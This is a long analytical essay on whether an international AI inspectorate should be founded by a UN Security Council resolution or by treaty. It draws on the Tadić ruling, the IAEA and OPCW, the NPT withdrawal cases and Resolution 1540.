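# Security Council Bodies and Treaty Agencies as Legal Foundations for AI Oversight

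## Two ways to create an international inspectorate

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments on 23 November 2026 to build a global framework for managing the risks of artificial intelligence, speaking at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him as wanting it "within the next year" and "backed by independent and credible oversight". The UN's own news service, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reported a softer request, that member states "begin discussions". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced AI models. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres repeated the call to the UN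 Security Council the next day. He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline would fall during his successor's term.

Both versions leave open what legal act would create the overseer. The choice of legal act largely determines which states must admit the overseer's staff, what those staff may examine, and who can send them home. The UN's existing AI bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments, provide evidence and discussion but have no power to inspect anyone.

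An international inspectorate is a body whose staff visit sites in different states, examine equipment and records, and report whether each state is meeting its obligations. For AI, the sites would mostly be data centres and company laboratories. Experience with arms control suggests that promises alone may not be enough. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security agreements and concluded that verification is essential. One of the five, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme.

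States have founded international inspectorates mainly through Security Council resolutions or treaties. In mixed forms, a treaty agency can take on a task from the Council, or a UN organ in which no state has a veto can set up its own investigative body.

### How the Security Council votes

The Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. CNN's *United Nations Security Council Fast Facts* lists fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Guterres complained in Bridgetown that the institutions of global governance "correspond to the reality of the world in 1945", and the list of permanent members is perhaps the clearest example.

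Each Security Council member has one vote. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting system*, a decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Council has long let such decisions pass when a permanent member abstains, although the phrase, read literally, would require all five to vote yes. In August 1947 the British representative announced that he would abstain on the Indonesian question and did not want the abstention to count as a veto. The Council's Syrian president replied that an intentional abstention was not a veto, and nobody challenged him, according to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a reference work on Council practice. A permanent member that disliked an AI inspectorate could therefore let it through by abstaining, without endorsing it.

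A veto is a permanent member's negative vote on a draft that would otherwise pass. Drafts also fail for lack of support. In December 2014 the United States voted against a draft on Palestine, but only eight members voted for it, so The Procedure of the UN Security Council does not class the American vote as a veto. Any seven members can therefore stop a resolution by withholding their votes, even if all five permanent members want it.

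Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but permanent members cannot veto them. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* notes that members disagreed in the UN's early years about which matters were procedural. It would be hard to argue that a resolution obliging states to open their data centres is procedural.

### From a vote to a binding duty

Five articles of the Charter explain how a vote among fifteen governments could oblige all 193 UN members to admit inspectors.

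Security Council decisions bind UN members under Article 25, in which members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A state gives this consent once, when it joins the UN, and the consent covers future decisions. The duty covers only decisions, so states may ignore the Council's recommendations.

The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. To use them, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that there has been aggression or a breach of the peace, or that there is at least a threat to the peace. It can then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, communications and diplomatic relations. Article 41 does not list inspectors among its examples, and the next section discusses whether it authorizes them.

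Article 29 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council establish the subsidiary organs it thinks necessary for its work. A subsidiary organ is a body that a UN organ creates by its own decision and can later change or abolish in the same way. Article 29 gives such a body no particular powers over states, so the Council has to rely on Chapter VII for those.

Finally, under Article 103, a state's Charter obligations prevail over any conflicting obligations under other international agreements. Article 25 makes carrying out Council decisions a Charter obligation, so those decisions prevail too. For example, if a trade agreement forbade its parties to demand access to foreign companies' source code, and the Council then ordered all states to give inspectors that access, a government could not cite the trade agreement as a reason to refuse.

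For AI, the least certain step is the Council's finding that there is a threat to the peace. A company's training run, which may turn out to harm nobody, fits those words less easily than an invasion does, and the Council would have to make its finding before any harm occurred for the inspectorate to prevent it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes the implications of AI for Article 39 as "underdeveloped". It also judges that the permanent members currently lack the consensus needed for a dedicated Council body on AI.

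### Council-created bodies and treaty agencies

A Council-created body is a subsidiary organ of the Security Council. The best-known inspectorate of this kind is UNSCOM, which inspected Iraq's weapons programmes from 1991 to 1998. A treaty agency is an organization that states create by treaty, with its own governing organs and budget. The two differ on four questions.

| | Council-created body | Treaty agency |
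|---|---|---|
| Who creates it? | The Security Council, by resolution | States, by negotiating and ratifying a treaty |
| Where do its powers come from? | The resolution, and behind it the Charter | The treaty, and any further agreements that a state accepts |
| Whom does it report to? | The Security Council | Its own governing organs, made up of member states |
| Who can end it? | The Security Council, by a new decision | The member states together; one state alone can only leave |

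The Security Council appears in every row of the left-hand column. It writes the inspectors' instructions, receives their reports and decides when their work is finished, so the chain of command is short and the inspectors depend heavily on fifteen governments. Treaty agencies divide these roles among several organs, and the two most relevant here divide them in similar ways.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Wasil and colleagues counted 178 member states in 2024. All of them sit in the General Conference, but the 35-seat Board of Governors is more powerful. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The Board picks the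 Director General by a two-thirds majority, subject to the General Conference's approval. No state has a veto in either organ. Inspectors' findings go to the Board, which can refer a state to the Security Council if it believes the state is breaking its obligations. The Board referred Iran after an opposition group revealed secret nuclear work there in 2002, and the Council then imposed sanctions. The agency cannot impose such sanctions itself.

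The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and had 193 member states by 2024. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and members must destroy any they hold while OPCW inspectors verify the destruction. The OPCW's founders modeled it on the IAEA. A conference of all the member states elects an Executive Council of 41, and a Director-General runs the organization from day to day. Besides routine inspections and investigations of alleged use, the convention allows challenge inspections, in which one member demands a short-notice inspection of any site in another. The members can also impose penalties themselves, and they suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention after it had used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections.

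### The idea of an "IAEA for AI"

In mid-2023, companies, academics and public figures, including Guterres and the Pope, suggested creating an agency like the IAEA for AI. The suggestion quickly drew criticism, partly because nobody had worked it out in detail. Belfield (2024) tried to supply that detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which describes four institutions for governing frontier AI (the largest and most capable general-purpose models), including an International AI Agency.

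This agency would have three tasks modelled on the IAEA's: developing safety standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and sharing its benefits. It would grow in stages. First, national AI safety institutes would test new models and pool their methods, which governments would turn into standards at international summits. Monitoring would then begin with published documents and remote checks, and trial audits of data centres would come last. Belfield points out that the IAEA also started small, with early safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. To encourage states to join, a companion agreement would bar exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries that did not comply. This would be a serious inducement for countries that import their chips, but a weaker one for the United States, whose export controls the scheme would build on.

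Belfield answers three objections. Critics doubted that the main powers agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957. Belfield finds considerable agreement that frontier AI could threaten national security, though no scientific consensus about future models, and expects testing to supply the evidence. Critics also objected that software is intangible and cannot be inspected like uranium. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible and expensive facilities. Others called the IAEA a failure, but Belfield thinks most assessments contradict this. The second reply is the most important, and it openly assumes that progress will continue to come largely from more computing power. If much of the progress came from better algorithms, or if developers could spread training across many sites, inspectors would have less to find.

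Proposals also differ on what such an agency should inspect. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, as international bodies do in civil aviation. Belfield's agency would inspect companies and data centres directly. The difference matters legally because a state gives up more by letting foreign inspectors into a private company's data centre than by letting them review its regulator's work.

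### The case for each route

The argument for founding an AI inspectorate through the Security Council can be put in four steps:

1. The Council's decisions bind every UN member, including members that had no vote on them.
2. Where a decision conflicts with a treaty, the decision prevails.
3. A body that the Council creates by such a decision inherits its force, so a state that shuts out the inspectors violates the Charter.
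4. A Council-created body therefore has more authority than a treaty agency, and more access.

The argument for a treaty runs differently:

1. A treaty agency inspects states that have consented to inspection.
2. Consent brings cooperation: governments declare their facilities, admit inspectors and answer their questions.
3. No single state can block the founding of the agency or close it afterwards.
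4. A treaty agency therefore lasts longer than a Council-created body, and over the years it sees more.

The two arguments make claims about access that may hold for different states, although they look incompatible. A Council decision is most useful when a government would never sign a treaty, while a treaty is most useful when a government is willing to be inspected but wants a say in the terms. Both arguments are harder to apply to the United States and China, whose companies lead in AI, because either country can veto a Council resolution or decline to join a treaty.

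The argument for a Security Council body assumes that legal force will secure access, which is doubtful. A resolution can give inspectors the right to enter a building, but people at the site still have to open the door, show them the right machines and explain the records. How often governments under a Council order have provided this cooperation is a historical question rather than a legal one.

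No single state can block the founding of a treaty agency or shut it down, and the case for a treaty relies on this. But a state that does not join also keeps its laboratories out, so an AI agency without American or Chinese membership could exist for decades and monitor very little of the work it was founded to oversee. The veto also still applies to enforcement, because when the IAEA's Board finds a serious breach, the power to order sanctions lies with the Security Council.

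The next sections test these premises against the law and the historical record, starting with whether the Charter allows the Council to create an inspectorate.

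## The Security Council's power to create new bodies

The UN Charter does not expressly say that the Security Council may create a court or an inspectorate. The Council sent weapons inspectors to Iraq in 1991, but Iraq had accepted them as a condition of a ceasefire, and no international court reviewed the arrangement. In May 1993 the Council founded the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) to try people accused of war crimes in the fighting there. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first defendant to stand trial, argued that the Council had no power to found it. The tribunal's appeals judges rejected his argument in the *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (2 October 1995). Anyone who wants the Council to found an AI inspectorate would probably have to rely on the judges' reasoning.

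### Tadić's objections and the judges' answers

Tadić's lawyers argued that only a treaty or an amendment to the Charter could create such a tribunal. The prosecutor replied that the tribunal had no authority to review its own creation, and that the matter was in any case political rather than legal. In August 1995 the trial judges agreed with the prosecutor and declined to rule on whether the tribunal had been lawfully created.

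The appeals judges took the opposite view. They reasoned that every court must be able to decide whether it has jurisdiction over a case, a principle called *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. An unlawful court would have no jurisdiction over anyone, so the judges could examine the tribunal's founding to decide whether it could try Tadić. They claimed no general power to review the Council's acts. On the political question, they cited the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main judicial organ, which had consistently answered legal questions even when the answers had political consequences. They conceded that the wider the Council's discretion under the Charter, the less there is for judges to review.

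The judges then considered whether there had been a threat to the peace, as Article 39 requires. They called such a threat "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression and allowed the Council wide discretion in finding one. But the Council is bound by the UN Charter, so its findings must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. The judges did not decide how strict this limit was because the case did not require it. War had broken out in the former Yugoslavia long before the Council acted. Even if it was only a civil war, the Council had already treated civil wars in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia as threats to the peace. Tadić also no longer disputed the finding on appeal.

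Tadić's lawyers had a stronger argument under Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force. Its examples are all economic and political measures that states carry out, whereas a tribunal is a judicial body that the UN runs itself. The judges answered that the examples are just illustrations. The article requires only that a measure not involve armed force, and a tribunal meets that condition. The wording also does not limit the Council to measures that states carry out, because it lets the Council decide on measures in general and call on UN members to apply them. The judges added that if the UN can act through its members, it can surely act directly through its own organs when it has the resources.

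This reasoning differs from the doctrine of implied powers, though lawyers sometimes confuse the two. Implied powers are powers that an organization needs to do its work but that its founding treaty does not spell out. The ICJ relied on them in 1954, when it held that the UN General Assembly could create a tribunal for disputes with UN staff. The Tadić judges saw no need to rely on them, because Articles 41 and 42 already gave the Council such a wide choice of measures. Defenders of an inspectorate would therefore have to show only that it is a measure that does not involve armed force, not that the Council needs it to do its work.

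Tadić's lawyers also argued that the Council, which is not a court, cannot delegate judicial powers it does not have. The judges replied that the Council had delegated no powers but had created a court as a means of keeping the peace, which is the Council's own function. They noted that the General Assembly had sent a peacekeeping force to the Middle East in 1956 without having military powers of its own. Another objection was that the tribunal had failed to bring peace to the region. The judges refused to assess a measure's legality by its later success, and left the choice of measures to the Council.

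The last objection drew on human rights treaties, which entitle anyone facing a criminal charge to a tribunal "established by law". One reading of the phrase requires a parliament to create the court. No UN court could meet that requirement, because the UN has no parliament, but the judges held that it applies only to national courts. A second reading requires the court's founder to have the power to make binding decisions, which the Council has when it acts under Chapter VII. The judges preferred a third, more demanding reading, under which a competent body must create the court by the proper procedures and the court must give defendants a fair trial. The ICTY's statute reproduced the fair-trial guarantees of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights almost word for word, so the tribunal met this standard. The judges also noted that the General Assembly had elected the tribunal's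 members and approved its budget.

### Weak points in the ruling

A ruling for Tadić would have ended the judges' own court. One of the five, Judge Li, thought they should not have taken up the question of whether the Council could create it. In a separate opinion published by the ICTY, Li called the review "ultra vires and unlawful" (ultra vires means beyond the tribunal's powers) because neither the statute nor the Charter let the tribunal examine Council resolutions. According to the case summary in *Chapter VII. Decisions and Advisory Opinions of International Tribunals*, Li still joined the other four judges in finding that the Council had been entitled to found the tribunal.

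No outside court has settled the matter. The ICJ came closest, when Libya challenged Council resolutions that required it to surrender two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. In a 1998 opinion, one judge concluded that the Court had no jurisdiction over the dispute about the resolutions' legality. The majority let the case go ahead, but the parties dropped it in 2003 before any ruling on the merits. In 2012, appeals judges at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which also owed its existence to a Council resolution, sided with Li on the power to review, holding that they could not review the Council's resolutions at all.

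Much of the ruling's authority probably comes from the fact that governments paid for the tribunal and eventually handed over its suspects. The Council also founded a second tribunal, for Rwanda, in November 1994. A state that objected to an AI inspectorate in 2027 would be disputing three decades of practice as well as the ruling.

The argument from logic is weaker than the rest, and inspectors would depend on it more than judges do. When the UN asks a government to search a building, the police act under their own country's law and answer to its courts, but UN staff searching the same building do neither. The ICTY mostly avoided this difficulty because it relied on others to make arrests. An inspectorate would face it on the first visit, so the founding resolution would have to define what inspectors may enter, copy and take away, and order states to admit them.

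### The Yugoslavia tribunal and the International Criminal Court

A few years later, states created a treaty court for similar crimes, the International Criminal Court (ICC). They adopted its treaty, the Rome Statute, in July 1998, and it came into force on 1 July 2002. The two courts are useful to compare because they did much the same work on different legal foundations.

The ICTY could try anyone for serious war crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia since 1991, whatever the suspect's nationality. The Belgrade government's opposition to the tribunal made no legal difference. The tribunal's jurisdiction also covered NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, including the actions of American pilots. The prosecutor examined complaints about the bombing and decided in 2000 not to open an investigation.

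About 125 states have joined the ICC, but not China, Russia or the United States. A joint statement recorded by UN Transcripts lists nine Security Council members as parties, of which only France and the United Kingdom are permanent members. The ICC can try nationals of other states for crimes on a member's territory. Otherwise it needs the state's consent or a referral from the Council. The Council referred the situation in Darfur, Sudan, to the court in 2005 through Resolution 1593.

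The tribunal's statute obliged all states to cooperate and let it take over cases from national courts. Germany, where Tadić was under investigation, transferred him to the tribunal on this basis. Governments in the former Yugoslavia were much less willing, and the tribunal had no police. NATO-led troops in Bosnia began seizing suspects in July 1997. Serbia surrendered its former president, Slobodan Milošević, in June 2001, the day before a conference at which Yugoslavia hoped to receive foreign aid. The European Union later made Croatia's and Serbia's progress towards membership depend on cooperation with the tribunal. Serbia arrested the last two fugitives in 2011, and by then the tribunal had accounted for all 161 people it had indicted. The legal duty gave other governments a reason to press for arrests, but it took troops and financial pressure to produce them. It is hard to see who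 could use either against the United States or China on behalf of AI inspectors.

The ICC has had less success obtaining arrests, even from its own members. Several of them failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, when he visited, and Mongolia received Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in September 2024 despite an ICC warrant. But the Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in March 2025, six years after leaving the court. At both courts, arrests have depended on whether a government with custody of the suspect saw some advantage in cooperating.

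A body's legal foundation affects who pays for it. All UN members paid for the ICTY through compulsory contributions, and its budget grew from $276,000 in 1993 to about $286 million for 2010 and 2011 combined. The ICC, which was created by treaty, gets its budget of about €195 million for 2025 mainly from its own members. When the Council referred Darfur to the ICC, it specified that the UN would bear none of the cost. A Council-created body has more states to fund it, but the General Assembly approves the UN budget. For an AI inspectorate, which would need costly specialists, a majority in the Assembly could therefore matter nearly as much as the vote in the Council.

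### How long each court could last

The Council meant the ICTY to be temporary but misjudged how long its work would take. In 2003 it called on the tribunal to finish all its work by 2010, and in 2010 it moved the date to the end of 2014. The tribunal closed in December 2017. A successor, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, took over the remaining work, including late appeals, sentence supervision and witness protection. In *Address to the United Nations Security Council*, its president, Gatti Santana (2026), dates its founding to 22 December 2010. In December 2025, UN Press' *Briefing Security Council, International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals Head Highlights Court’s* reported that the Mechanism's staff had fallen by about 70 per cent and its budget by half in six years.

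The founding resolution established the Mechanism for four years, followed by further two-year periods unless the Council decided otherwise, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Council also votes on the prosecutor's term, and in 2024 it reappointed Serge Brammertz until 30 June 2026 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining (UN Press, *Adopting Resolution 2740 (2024), Security Council Reappoints Serge Brammertz of Belgium*, 2024).

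Latif (2026), in *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?*, reported that Russia, with China's support, used negotiations over the next renewal of Brammertz's term to demand a closing date for the whole Mechanism. Most other members refused, warning of harm to the enforcement of sentences, the protection of witnesses and the archives. Brammertz's term ran out without agreement. Three days later, Russia's foreign ministry announced that the Mechanism had ceased to exist because the Council had not adopted the resolution it needed to continue, according to *Русија* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Србија. Γαραντζιώτη (2026), in *Εννέα χώρες απορρίπτουν τον ρωσικό ισχυρισμό περί παύσης λειτουργίας του Μηχανισμού*, reported for the Cyprus News Agency that nine Council members rejected the statement in August and maintained that the Mechanism continues under its statute and the Council's resolutions.

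The Mechanism meanwhile kept working. On 29 August it announced that Dutch authorities would not criminally investigate the death of Ratko Mladić, the former Bosnian Serb commander, who had been serving a life sentence for genocide (AFP, *No Dutch investigation into Mladic's death*, 2026).

The wording of the founding resolution seems to favor the nine members' position, although the Council's habit of passing a resolution at each renewal gives Russia some support. If the Mechanism's mandate had ended on a fixed date, Russia could have closed it by vetoing an extension. The drafters of an AI inspectorate would have to choose between a fixed end date and wording like the Mechanism's, and their choice could decide whether the inspectorate survives its first serious dispute with a permanent member.

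The ICC has no end date and needs no renewal, so states put pressure on it in other ways. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. Hungary gave notice in June 2025, with effect a year later, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they would leave too. These departures do not threaten the court's existence, but each narrows its reach. The United States, which never joined, sanctioned eleven ICC judges and prosecutors in 2025 under an order issued that February, freezing any assets they hold in the United States and barring Americans from providing them with services. A state can therefore do considerable damage to a treaty's agency without being party to the treaty. AI inspectors would be especially vulnerable to such sanctions if they depended on American software and cloud computing.

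### Would AI development count as a threat to the peace?

Most of the Tadić reasoning about Article 41 also applies to an AI inspectorate. Inspectors use no armed force, and they would work directly for the UN, as the tribunal did. The objections about judicial power and about courts "established by law" would largely not apply unless the inspectorate could also punish companies or people. But the inspectorate would have less protection from the Council. The judges insisted that the ICTY was not an ordinary subsidiary organ under its creator's full control, and they based its independence on its being a court. Inspectors could not make this argument, so the founding resolution would have to specify any independence they were to have.

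The ruling helps much less with Article 39, because the case arose from a war and the defendant no longer disputed that the war threatened the peace. The Council has never found that AI development threatens the peace.

The Security Council has found that dangers other than war can threaten international peace and security. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat, after the disease had killed more than two thousand people. Its finding that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat is a closer precedent for AI, because it concerns possible future harm. A threat is by definition something that has not yet happened, so the Council would not have to wait for a disaster to make a similar finding about AI.

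The legal strength of a finding would depend largely on how the Council described the danger. A finding about AI development in general would cover hospital software and translation programs, and would be hard to reconcile with the limit that the Tadić judges drew from the UN's purposes. A narrower finding, for instance about models capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, would be easier to defend and would resemble the finding on weapons. A court would be unlikely to overturn it, given how much discretion the judges allowed the Council.

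Getting the Council to make the finding is harder. The NYU Center on International Cooperation points out that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct, whereas AI often involves private companies and systems whose workings are difficult to observe. The Center also expects permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulating it. The Council's informal dialogue on AI on 2 September 2026 was about how AI might help prevent and resolve conflicts.

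The Council's recent voting record is also discouraging. It adopted 14 resolutions in the first half of 2026, only eight of them unanimously, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In the decade to 2023, 84 per cent of its resolutions were unanimous. Resolutions do not need unanimity, and permanent members vetoed only one draft in those six months, but veto counts omit drafts that Council members shelve because they expect a permanent member to veto them.

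At the end of July, Security Council members had still not agreed on who would chair the Council's existing subsidiary organs, the longest such delay since records of these decisions began in 1979. China and Russia do not recognize a revived committee on sanctions against Iran, and because members settle all the chairs as a package, that dispute delayed the appointments for every committee. An AI body that needed a chair from among the Council's members could likewise be delayed for months by a dispute unrelated to AI.

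### Purpose and proportionality

Any measure under Chapter VII must serve to maintain or restore peace, so even after a valid finding, the Council could not give inspectors powers unrelated to that purpose. The Council stated this purpose when it founded the Yugoslavia tribunal, and it limited the tribunal to serious crimes committed in that region from 1991 onwards.

Many international lawyers also say that a measure should be proportionate, meaning that it should go no further than the threat requires. The Tadić judges applied no such test, and how strictly it binds the Council is open to dispute. Applied to AI, the test would favour an inspectorate with a narrow remit. The Council could easily connect a threat to the peace with a power to check the largest training runs and examine test results for specified dangers. It would be harder to make that connection for a power to read any company's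 source code or customer records, and many governments would suspect that the inspectors were gathering commercial secrets for a rival.

No court can strike down a Council resolution for exceeding these limits, but courts can make one difficult to carry out. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union rules that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a Council committee had listed as a supporter of terrorism, because Kadi had had no chance to answer the accusations. The judgment applied only to the European rules as they affected Kadi and left the Council's own resolutions in force. An AI company with a data centre in Europe could try to challenge an inspection order in the same way. Such a challenge would be less likely to succeed if the founding resolution let companies contest an order before an independent reviewer.

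## Binding states that refuse to take part

A rule binds a state if the state acts unlawfully by breaking it, whether or not the state obeys in practice. Binding force gives other governments grounds to demand compliance and sometimes to retaliate, but a government may break a binding rule for decades if it can withstand the consequences. The case for founding an AI inspectorate through the Security Council depends heavily on binding force.

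### Staying out of a treaty, and leaving one

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates duties only for states that consent to it. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges all but five of its members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they did not break the treaty when they built nuclear weapons.

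States that do join can usually leave. Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same clause in Article XVI, with ninety days' notice. Under both treaties, the departing state alone decides whether the events justify leaving. The notice period gives other governments some time to persuade the state to stay. For AI, three months might be too little, since a developer could carry out much of a large training run in that time. A draft AI agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, would require twelve months' notice.

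North Korea, which joined the NPT in 1985, is the only state that has announced its withdrawal. In March 1993, after IAEA inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites, it gave the required three months' notice, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, having just expelled the inspectors, it announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day, arguing that only one day of the 1993 notice period remained. Many governments rejected this argument, and the treaty's members have never agreed on whether North Korea is still one of them. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council adopted no resolution in response.

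The Council acted only in 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then, on 9 October, a nuclear device. Five days later, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the NPT. It also obliged the country to follow the treaty's rules for members and to give the IAEA more access than those rules require. The Council thus made a treaty's terms binding on a state that claimed to have left the treaty.

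North Korea did not comply, and tested five more nuclear devices between 2009 and 2017. IAEA inspectors returned to its main nuclear site in 2007, but only under a deal North Korea had negotiated with five other governments in exchange for fuel oil and political concessions. It expelled them again in 2009. Latvia's ambassador told the Council that North Korea's weapons programmes still violate multiple resolutions, and that the committee overseeing the sanctions had been unable to work properly for two years, since a Russian veto ended its panel of experts (Pavļuta-Deslandes, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes*). North Korea is an extreme case, and a government that depends more on foreign trade would have more to lose by defying the Council. Even so, negotiation brought inspectors into the country for almost two years, which the Council's order alone had not done.

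Iran may become the second state to leave the treaty. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers wanted to fast-track a withdrawal bill, many of them arguing that membership brings "nothing but losses". The Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) quoted a member of the parliament's national security committee who expected Iran to stay, on instructions from higher officials. The lawmaker thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating withdrawal could be harmful. On 27 October the Security Council discussed a finding of non-compliance that the IAEA's Board had referred to it (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement at UN Security Council Briefing on Non-proliferation*, 2026). The Russian magazine Profile (2026) reported on 23 November that withdrawal bills were now registered in parliament.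 The right to leave therefore gives a government some leverage even if it stays, because inspectors and their supporters have to consider whether pressing harder will drive the state out.

The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving the UN, but it resumed its place in September 1966, and the UN treated the interval as a pause in cooperation. No other member has tried to leave. In practice, a government cannot escape a Council decision by giving notice, the way it can leave a treaty.

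### What Resolution 1540 requires

For most of its history the Council used its binding powers on particular conflicts. Even in the 1990s, when it set up war crimes tribunals and administered territories, its measures concerned a specific place, as Marschik (2005) points out in *The Security Council as World Legislator?*. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets, with no limit of time or place. Several of these duties came from a treaty that the General Assembly had adopted in 1999 and only four states had ratified. The Council made these duties binding on all UN members with a single vote.

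Resolution 1540 applied the same technique to weapons of mass destruction. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that supplied other states' nuclear programmes. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that the existing treaties differed in membership and provisions, and that private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were playing a growing part in the trade. An American-led scheme for intercepting shipments was voluntary and open only to invited states.

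The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* first finds that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace and security, and then invokes Chapter VII. It imposes three main duties on all states:

1. They must give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use such weapons.
2. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use the weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does.
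3. They must control the relevant materials at home, which means keeping account of them, guarding them, policing borders, and licensing exports, with penalties for violations.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organization "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The duty to legislate therefore does not restrict a government's own weapons programme. The resolution also preserves states' rights under the existing weapons treaties and leaves the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW unchanged.

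Governments have considerable freedom in carrying out these duties. They legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", and the resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective", the standards their laws must meet. It introduces the three main duties with the verb "decides", which signals a binding order. But it only "calls upon" states to submit a first report within six months, so the duty to report is legally less certain than the duty to legislate.

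### What the 1540 Committee can do

The resolution created a committee of all fifteen Council members, initially for two years, to report on how states were implementing it. This 1540 Committee is assisted by a Group of Experts, who read states' reports and maintain a matrix for each country, a standard table of the resolution's requirements and the national measures that meet them. Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, cites a figure of 64,076 possible measures from the Committee's 2016 review, or 332 for each of the 193 UN members. The Committee uses the matrices to find gaps and arrange help, but says they do not measure compliance.

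The experts can visit a country only at its invitation. They have no right to inspect a laboratory or a port, and the Committee does not rule on whether a state has broken the resolution. According to the Stimson Center, the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted, and they are not allowed to tell a government directly how best to carry out its duties. The resolution contains no sanctions, so the Council would have to take a new decision to punish a state for ignoring it.

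Costa Rica shows how the system works when a government is willing. In August 2025 it began drafting a national action plan with help from the Organization of American States. At a second workshop in April 2026, more than forty participants from nearly twenty ministries and institutions turned the plan's priorities into specific measures, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office. Germany paid for the workshop. Such help is useful to a government that lacks lawyers or customs specialists, but it would do little to make an unwilling government cooperate.

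By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted a first report and 157 had named an official as a contact point, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The eight states that had not reported were the same as in 2024, when the Committee wrote to them and met several of them, and in August 2025, when its chair briefed the Council. According to the UN summary of that briefing, there were also 48 national action plans and 33 requests for assistance from 24 states.

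These numbers are high for reports that governments first owed in October 2004, but they are a better measure of reporting than of actual control. UNODA notes that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, have passed national export control legislation. Some of the other five may control exports through general customs law, but the region still has large gaps more than two decades after the Council ordered every state to establish such controls. In a survey that the Stimson Center describes, researchers reached 105 national contact points and received only 34 replies. Many of those who answered found reporting difficult and were unsure of their role.

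The Committee has lasted much longer than its original two years. In November 2022 the Council unanimously extended its mandate to 30 November 2032, with a review of the resolution's implementation due by December 2027, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). The negotiations had been difficult, particularly over how much freedom the experts should have. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes a proposed annex setting out the experts' responsibilities, which Mexico, the lead negotiator, removed after Russia objected. Earlier that year Russia had warned against letting the Committee become "an invigilator, controller or judge".

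The experts still need the Committee's approval for their proposals, and any of its fifteen members can block a proposal by objecting. Even the ten elected members have this power, which they lack over Council resolutions. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. By the following March the Committee had six experts instead of nine, and no chair. One of its main achievements that year was a voluntary guide to export controls. The Council had asked the Committee in 2011 to consider writing a technical guide.

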